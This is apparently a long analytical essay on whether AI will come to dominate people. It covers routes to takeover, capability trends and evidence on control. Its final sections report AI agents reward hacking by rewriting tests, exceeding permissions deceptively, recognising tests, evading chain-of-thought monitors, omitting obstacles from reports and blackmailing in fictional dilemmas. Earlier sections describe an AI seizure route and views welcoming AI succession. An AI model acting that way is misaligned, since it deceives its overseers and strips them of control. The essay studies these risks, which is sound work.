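A more optimistic view is that goodwill would come with intelligence. The essay *Are we their chimps?* predicts that a mind with a rich understanding of human philosophy, history and psychology would come to identify with people and treat them kindly, but it presents this as a hypothesis about something that does not exist yet. The human record is discouraging, since people keep clearing chimpanzees' forests even though biologists now understand a great deal about what chimpanzees need.

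### Whether AIs would have to act as one

A takeover would be much less likely if it required all AI systems to act together. One commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, argues that a single AI would have to outdo the vast majority of other agents, human and artificial, to control the world. The commenter thinks this is extremely unlikely because specialists tend to beat generalists. Thousands of competing systems would also help people, since some AIs could watch and restrain the others.

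The Center for War/Peace Studies, an American group that favours world government, argues that a balance of competing AGIs would fail and do greater damage along the way, and expects the first AGI to become a world government instead (CWPS 2025). AIs might not balance each other because copies of the same model share the same training and so, presumably, the same inclinations. If one copy would betray its owners in certain circumstances, a million copies in those circumstances might do so without communicating.

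A group can dominate others without being united. Humans have never acted as one bloc and have fought each other for much of their history, yet they dominate every other animal. European powers fought each other over North America while its native peoples lost control of the continent. Competition among AI systems would protect people only if some of the strongest systems stayed on the human side. It could also make things worse by forcing each owner to give its AI more freedom in order to keep up.

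### Seizure

AI could become dominant by taking control, by ending up with control as people are gradually displaced, or by people choosing to give it control.

In their account of what they call the dominance doctrine, Amadori and colleagues describe how an AI developer could seize power. First, AI becomes able to do most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer depends on the speed of human experts. A small lead then grows, because the developer with the best AI also improves it the fastest. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons, cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and automated industry on an enormous scale. Eventually it can easily neutralise every rival, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage.

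Those who hold this doctrine usually expect a state to win and assume that it can control its own AI. If it could, humans would still be dominant, although most of them would have lost their say. The same steps lead to AI dominance if the system stops obeying at some point, perhaps after cooperating until then. "Control Inversion", an essay discussed in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, argues that advanced AI will absorb power from its builders rather than grant them more.

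An AI takeover would require all of Ngo's premises to hold, and the AI would also need considerable physical power. The AI runs in buildings people own, on electricity people supply, and a takeover that cut off the electricity would destroy it. The AI would have to gain control of factories, robots and power plants, or of enough people who run them, before anyone noticed and intervened. This would be much easier if people had already connected it to those things for ordinary commercial reasons.

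### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose power even if no AI wanted it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because these systems have always needed people.

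People influence the economy by earning and spending money. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and pay for labour stayed near 60% of national output for over a century. People can buy coffee because they earn money, and farmers, shippers and baristas supply it to earn money too. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money stops going to workers. A firm that has people check every decision will lose to one that does not. Workers also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers even more reason to use AI. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete.

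States change in a similar way. They have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and run the offices, which is partly why they have educated citizens and given them rights. Countries that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in the same position, and if machines also did its policing, there would be no officers to refuse an order. Culture also loses a safeguard. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but machines could keep it going. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when an erratic personality called "Sydney" appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. News stories about it entered the training data of other models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in systems from other companies.

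People could use one system to protect themselves from another, for instance by having the state share out the profits of AI. But citizens living on state payments would lose their leverage over the state once it no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden" and know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get food and land because machines outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to absolute disempowerment in which capable AI spreads widely, people lose their jobs, and they finally cannot afford to survive.

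If a few owners directed the machines, humans would still be in charge, though very few of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect even the owners to lose control, because AI work would be too fast, too large and too complex for anyone to oversee. The owners would still own the machines but would no longer make the decisions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out human resistance. In his reading, all its feedback loops make matters worse, as if people would watch their own decline without acting. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines two decades later. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better, and Hollywood writers have already struck for rules on its use. He expects rival movements for and against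 AI, and different outcomes in the United States, Europe and China. Fear of advanced AI could thus disrupt societies before the technology itself does, which he calls a "social singularity".

This is a strong objection to any smooth and uniform decline, but weaker evidence that people would win. Jedlička admits that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects, and the looms remained in use. Kulveit and colleagues did foresee resistance, and argue that AI companies would use their wealth to shape opinion and law, while states with AI surveillance could stop protests early. Differences between countries could preserve human control in some places, but a country that held back might fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons. The timing of resistance probably matters most, because strikes and elections work best while employers and governments still need people.

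### Handover

In the personal blog *The AGI Safety Playbook Is Broken*, omid-sar writes that some supporters of handing control to AI consider superintelligence inevitable and believe that only a superintelligent AI could steer humanity towards a good future. Their plan depends on first building an AI that shares human interests. The handover could happen in small steps. For example, a government might let AI advise on interest rates, find that the rates are better when officials do not interfere, and then make interference illegal.

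People remain dominant as long as they can take back the power they give AI, just as a company's board outranks a chief executive it can dismiss. People lose that dominance when taking the power back is no longer practical, perhaps because nobody remembers how to do the work AI has taken over.

If safety research produces AI whose goals reliably match people's, that AI is unlikely to seize power, but people might be more willing to hand power to it. Solving the problem in Ngo's third premise would therefore reduce the chance of a catastrophe more than the chance of AI dominance.

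| Route | Must AI have goals that conflict with ours? | What people do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Yes | Try to prevent it, or notice too late | AI needs physical power before anyone reacts |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Adopt AI for ordinary reasons | Resistance while people are still needed |
| Handover | No, and people must believe that it has none | Choose it | Few people may want it, and some would fight it |

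A seizure requires all four premises to be true, so doubt about any of them lowers its probability. Dominance could come about through any of the three routes, so each one adds to the total probability of dominance. If LeCun is right that machines will never want power, that rules out only the first route.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most complete opposing case, that none of the three routes is close, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society without coming to dominate it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, not as something like a separate species, and they think control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

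In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with lawyers. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. AI companies can invent quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think diffusion through the economy takes decades because organisations have to change their habits, rules and staff, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

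"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they argue that vague use of the word "intelligence" has led people to confuse the two. An extremely capable system may still have no power to change anything, because power also depends on money, legal authority, equipment and access, which people grant or withhold. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of directing and checking AI. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea.

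Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that an AI could not remove many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits "are (and should be)" outside the system. For example, a program that needs permission to sign a contract would still need it after becoming more capable. *At a glance*, their list of their most important essays, summarises a 2025 essay as claiming that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts, and an August 2026 essay as claiming that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The August claim rests on two case studies and may soon be out of date, but the argument about outside limits does not depend on it.

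These are good reasons to think that a sudden seizure is unlikely while people keep AI away from critical systems, but they are less reassuring about the slower routes. The words "and should be" make the limits partly a recommendation, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would lead people to lift them. A firm that lets its AI sign contracts moves faster than one that does not. Diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor see as a brake, is also how gradual disempowerment happens.

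Slow diffusion also affects the date of a takeover more than its eventual probability. If AI takes forty years rather than ten to spread through the economy, the chance of dominance by 2040 falls sharply, but the chance by 2200 falls only if people use the extra time to secure their control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will, because the long path from invention to use gives them many chances to intervene. They describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's, but write "We do not know" about what comes after it.

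Critics have also attacked the comparison with older technologies. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that the gradual arrival of AI's effects does not show that AI is continuous with earlier inventions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, but if machines replace brains as well, it is unclear what people would move to. The essay adds that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of even a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. If so, the two sides may agree about how much AI will do and disagree only about whether supervising it amounts to control, which depends on whether supervisors understand the work and can reject it or simply approve whatever they receive.

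### Whether succession would be welcome

The probability that AI becomes dominant is separate from whether that would be good. AI Impacts' summary combines them in its conclusion that humans would lose control of the future and that the future would lose most of its value. An estimate of the probability of dominance concerns only the loss of control, which some people expect and welcome.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the method of training machines by reward, has argued for this view since at least 2023. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no single government or shared outlook that could coordinate a decision to stop AI development, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will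 gain resources and power over time. He concluded that either AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He sees this as a great stage in the history of the universe, in which designed things take over from things that merely copy themselves, and suggests that people could regard the new minds as offspring and be proud of them. Moravec felt much the same about his "mind children". Daniel Faggella, an American AI analyst, wants people to aim only for a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it determine the future.

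Sutton's fourth step needs the most support, because it restates the link between intelligence and dominance, for which the human case is only weak evidence. The succession he calls inevitable could also be by augmented humans, who would not be AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merger of people and machines was probably the best outcome, because two species that both want to be dominant would come into conflict.

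Succession could be regrettable even if the machines were not cruel. Kulveit and colleagues call even a comfortable loss of control an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources to ends they had chosen. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines humans who are devoted to ants, to test whether well-meant dominance could ever be satisfactory. In one of his fictional memoirs, a human building a bridge for her colony drops the work to help kill an anteater. He considers several versions of such devotion and finds none completely satisfactory from the ants' point of view. Likewise, a machine that sincerely wanted to serve people might have no good answer to what serving them meant.

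How desirable people find succession still affects how likely it is, mainly through the handover route. CWPS urges people to help the first AGI settle into a benign attitude towards humanity instead of trying to control it forever, and a government that took this advice would make AI dominance more likely. If the idea horrifies most people, they will resist for as long as they can. But Sutton's first step applies to them too, because a world with no common government cannot easily enforce a refusal, and a handover by one powerful state could pressure others to follow.

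## Trends in what AI can do

Ngo's first premise, that people will build AI much more intelligent than they are, is the easiest of his four to test by measurement. Nobody can measure intelligence in general, so researchers track things they can count, such as the length of the tasks an AI can finish, its scores across many tests, and the price and supply of the computing power it uses.

### How long a task AI can finish

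The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools it can use on its own, then tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating and rescore them. METR then fits a curve to the results:

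chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the human time for a task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. If k is 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours.

An AI with a two-hour horizon usually works several times faster than a person. It succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The task times come from people who were new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

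*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, estimated that the best models of the time had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more long tasks. The doubling time was 196.5 days for the whole series but 130.8 days for models released since 2023. By May the best model was too capable for the tasks to measure its horizon well, and METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

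*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The lengths of the new tasks are partly estimates, so the latest figures are less certain than the early ones.

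### One extrapolation

Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026. To reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, it must grow 50-fold, which is 5.64 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would take a little over 20 months, until July 2028. The table shows other doubling times and a second target of 80,000 hours, about a forty-year career.

| Doubling time | Working year | Forty-year career |
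|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest) | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 130.8 days (models since 2023) | November 2028 | October 2030 |
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | December 2029 | October 2032 |
| 12 months | July 2032 | November 2037 |

The waiting time is proportional to the doubling time but grows only with the logarithm of the target. A target forty times as long adds 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months at the latest rate. Similarly, if the starting horizon were really four hours instead of 40, every date in the first row would be only a year later. The dates could therefore be wrong by decades only if the doublings slow down a great deal or long tasks in a test poorly predict performance on real work.

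METR assumes that the time horizon doubles at a constant rate because this fits the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that speeds up. It has not fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because the data do not yet show any levelling off and the early part of such a curve looks the same as an exponential. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last, AI would reach a working-year horizon in January 2029. If each took 10% less time, AI would reach it in March 2028, and the formula would produce infinitely many doublings by November 2029. That is impossible, so any such steady acceleration must end at some point.

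### The same curve on real work

METR's tasks come with full instructions and an answer that a computer can check, but most work has neither. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete tasks from its own researchers. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

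Fitting METR's curve to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, a doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because they use just two task lengths and extend the curve well below both. OpenAI's staff may also have changed what they asked for as the agents improved.

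In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam corrects for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools and also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, along with nine minutes for Google. Projections from METR's chart are 33 times longer than his OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than his Google figure. He concludes that such charts badly overstate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so performance on real work would reach today's projected level in about a year and a half if it improved as fast as test scores. The OpenAI figures suggest that it improves nearly that fast when measured at 50% success but lags far behind at 80%. Which success rate matters depends on how easily someone can check the work. A programmer who can test code by running it gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a hospital could not use such an agent to set drug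 doses.

### Capability indices

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model by finding the values that best fit all the scores. This puts models that never took the same test on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Epoch estimates that the trend since late 2024 has been a rise of about 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

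By Naam's rule of thumb, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months. These results closely match METR's two recent figures, but the rule comes from models that METR had already tested, so the match is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. It warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

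*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody knows whether a ten-point gain near the top of the index is as big an improvement as one lower down. The index climbs in a nearly straight line while the time horizon curves steeply upwards, although both describe the same models. A claim that AI progress has doubled in speed therefore always depends on the scale used. A forecast of when AI will finish a year-long task depends less on the scale because it refers to a fixed threshold.

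Tests also stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. Suppose a model starts at 50% on some test and its odds of a correct answer double every four months. After one year it scores 89%, after two 98.5%, and after three 99.8%. The model improves as much in the third year as in the first, but its score rises by only about one point. Flawed questions can easily hide a change that small. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the questions in SWE-Bench Verified, a popular programming test, are faulty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, finds that models often get nearly everything right on leading tests within two years of the tests' release.

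The way testers run a test can change the score more than a new model does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, when it could keep its reasoning between moves. It scored 62.7% when the testers deleted that reasoning after every move, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports.

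### Cost and computing power

In the surveys, human-level machine intelligence means AI that is both better and cheaper than human workers. If the cost of reaching a given test score fell tenfold every year, an AI that costs as much as a person for some job today would cost a tenth as much next year and a hundredth as much the year after.

The number of agents that companies can run depends on the supply of chips as well as on price. If computing capacity grew fourfold a year for three years, capacity for a million agents today would become capacity for 64 million. Better chips both lower prices and add capacity, so multiplying the rate at which prices fall by the rate at which capacity grows would count some of the same progress twice. Use is growing fast at OpenAI, which reports that its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

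Sarma and colleagues trust trends in computing more than most other inputs to AI forecasts, because the trends follow the economics of hardware and investors are betting their own money on them. But these trends measure what goes into AI, so they support a forecast that companies will be able to run enormous numbers of capable agents, if such agents exist.

### The mathematical results of 2026

AI has moved furthest past people in mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open since 1946. The Decoder reports that a week later human researchers adapted the counterexample's technique to disprove another major conjecture. In July an Anthropic model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about when certain functions can be reversed, and mathematicians verified the result by the next morning, according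 to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI then showed that it could produce such results in bulk. In October it released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solutions of special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about one in 17 of the problems it was given. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so they do not support the idea that AI merely searches for exceptions faster than people can.

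On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities that maintain Lean and its library verified the proof. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Alpöge guided Claude to the right setting for the argument, but he says "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

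These results are part of a much larger trend. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

Good hoped in 1962 that machine intelligence had no ceiling. The results of 2026 are strong evidence that it is not limited to the human level, at least where a computer can check the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and points out that this includes improving AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would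 find some (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

Failures matter less in mathematics than in most other work, because a failed proof does little harm and a correct one is permanent. Willison (2026) points out that nobody knows how many problems OpenAI tried before it announced ten results in August. Its October model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. A person who solved that share of the same problems would still be among the greatest mathematicians in history, but a machine that ran a power grid with that success rate would be useless.

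### Judgment, reliability and physical work

METR's November update also included work without a checkable answer. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", said he was not surprised. Results were similar at Epoch, where Hong tested six models on the organisation's own office tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead its capability index.

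Small error rates can also compound over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and never catches its mistakes finishes a 20-step job correctly 54% of the time and a 100-step job 5% of the time. Agents do catch some of their errors, so they do better than this on long tasks.

Some mistakes come from misunderstanding the request. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. METR's tasks and the mathematical results involve only work done on a computer, so they are a poor guide to physical work. Slow progress in physical work would delay AI dominance more than it would delay superhuman thought, because an AI could not replace people entirely without running factories and power plants.

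Output can also grow much less than test scores suggest. Suppose that AI makes programmers 2.8 times as fast at writing code, but coding is only a little over a third of the work of releasing a program. If the rest, such as testing, decisions and sales, goes as slowly as before, programmers will release only about 30% more programs. Such delays are one reason to expect the slow spread of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor predict, but the delays could shrink quickly if AI took over the other tasks too.

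### AI that speeds up AI research

The extrapolations would give dates that are too late if AI sped up the research that produces better AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it is the modern form of Good's intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research to be the best early sign of rapid gains in capability.

In the most detailed measurement so far, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI there was improving about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its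 own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80% of the speed-up could be due to the use of AI in research. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been only 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

This result is hard for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam offers two other explanations. One is that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. The other is faster growth in spending and other inputs, which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find appears to explain much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but he thinks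 the unreleased models rule this out.

OpenAI's account suggests that people still do the most important part of the work. Its agents succeed on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of tasks that involve writing the code that runs finished models. Its staff attribute the core ideas behind its latest models mostly to people. One researcher told the company that he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

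A doubling in research speed is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how much more of the work AI can take over. Suppose AI does a fraction f of research work instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast if AI does half the work, ten times as fast if it does 90%, and 100 times as fast if it does 99%. After a doubling, research could stay at that speed indefinitely if the other half of the work needs judgment that AI cannot learn, but it would speed up explosively if AI keeps taking over what remains.

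A shortage of chips could also hold research back, because a company with a hundred times as many AI researchers might not have enough computers to run all their experiments. If progress grew with the square root of the product of thinking and computing power, a hundredfold increase in thinking alone would make research only ten times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

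Energy is another constraint. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses about as much electricity as one large nuclear reactor produces. If its power use doubled every year, after five years it would need the output of about thirty reactors.

The supply of data may limit some abilities much more than others. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train models on a practically unlimited number of problems in mathematics and coding. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training is harder when nobody can say clearly or quickly whether an attempt has worked, as when a scientist decides what to study next. If judgment depends on examples whose outcomes take years to appear, it may improve slowly however many chips a company buys.

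If AI progress became twice as fast again, the doubling time would fall to 1.8 months and AI would reach the working-year horizon in September 2027 instead of July 2028. If shortages of chips, power or useful data pushed the doubling time back to a year, AI would reach it in July 2032.

### Surpassing people and replacing them

Trends in what AI can do are mainly evidence about whether and when it will surpass people. Suppose that someone in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all kinds of thinking by 2050, and a 20% chance that it would then become dominant. Their estimate that AI would become dominant by this route was 12%. If the results of 2026 raised the first figure to 95%, the estimate would rise to 19%. Further records could raise it to at most 20%, because they would not change the second figure. Time horizons and capability indexes don't measure who owns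 the machines, who can switch them off or who chooses their work. For example, Alpöge chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's staff chose the 4,000 problems.

Faster progress could raise the second figure indirectly. If AI research goes twice as fast, lawmakers and safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new ability, and the people Jedlička expects to resist have less time to organise before employers and governments stop needing people. Slower progress in judgment and physical work would lower the figure by giving these groups more time.

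The trends hardly matter to the question of "AI rather than aliens". Even if every date in the table were a century too early, the chance of aliens arriving during that extra century would be only about 2 in 100 million at the naive rate.

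## Signs of who holds control

Signs that power is passing from people to AI would include machines that disobey and stay uncorrected, decisions that people hand over and can't take back, and a decline in how much people's pay and opinions matter. Most of the evidence visible by late 2026 is weaker, because capable, popular machines that sometimes disobey would exist whether AI was on its way to dominance or people were going to stay in charge.

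Weighing each sign therefore requires estimating how probable it would be if people still hold control in 2100, and how probable if AI has become dominant by then. Both estimates have to be rough judgments, because nobody can measure either probability. They are usually close together, because the 2020s would probably look much the same whether AI took over in the 2080s or never did. All of these signs concern whether AI becomes dominant at all, and none changes the odds of AI rather than aliens becoming dominant.

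### Cheating

Researchers can test directly whether AI does what people tell it to do. In early December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI uses a loophole to score well without doing the task, such as by rewriting the test that checks its work. Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

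GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 also lead Epoch's capability index, so greater ability has not meant more cheating so far. Gray Swan attributes the cheating to training, since a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan wants a rate "very close to 0%" because agents meet chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that took 0.8% of 50 such chances a day would cheat at least once on about a third of days.

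Gray Swan also tests whether attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. These are serious security failures, but they are hardly evidence that AI is gaining control, because a hijacked agent works for the human who hijacked it.

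Cheating also occurs outside Gray Swan's scenarios. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports it in all of the institute's own capability tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both acted deceptively and exceeded its permissions. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR also thinks these agents were far from able to keep an unauthorised copy of an AI running against a determined effort to shut it down.

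In 2026, a model under test attacked an outside company's computers. OpenAI then built a test that gives models hard or impossible tasks and records whether they go beyond the targets they have permission to touch. Without the public product's safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond those targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Misbehaviour of this kind would be perhaps 90% likely in 2026 even if people were going to stay in charge, because new machines often malfunction and engineers usually fix them. It might be 95% likely if AI were going to become dominant. These figures are so close that the misbehaviour raises the odds of AI dominance by only about 6%. The fall from 48% to zero would be evidence that people will stay in charge if it held up outside the test.

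### Tests that a model recognises

Whether human control holds up depends on models behaving the same way when nobody is testing them. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of obedience. The two newer models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but were more likely to omit obstacles, such as a missing file, from their reports. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent made these omissions much rarer.

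Two other findings matter more for control. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Such models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other programs to scan it for plans to cheat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects this monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most, though he grants that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. He also argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the problem harder.

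A little arithmetic shows how much test awareness could hide. If a model recognises a fraction r of tests and always behaves well in those, then

true rate of cheating = measured rate ÷ (1 − r)

If the measured rate is 0.8%, the true rate would be 1.6% if the model recognised half the tests and 8% if it recognised 90% of them, assuming it always behaved well in the tests it recognised. No one knows what share of tests the model recognises, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it.

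Training can create a similar gap between a test score and the behaviour it is meant to measure. In one test, older Claude models faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training them on very similar cases greatly reduced the blackmail but did not improve their results on separate audits. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

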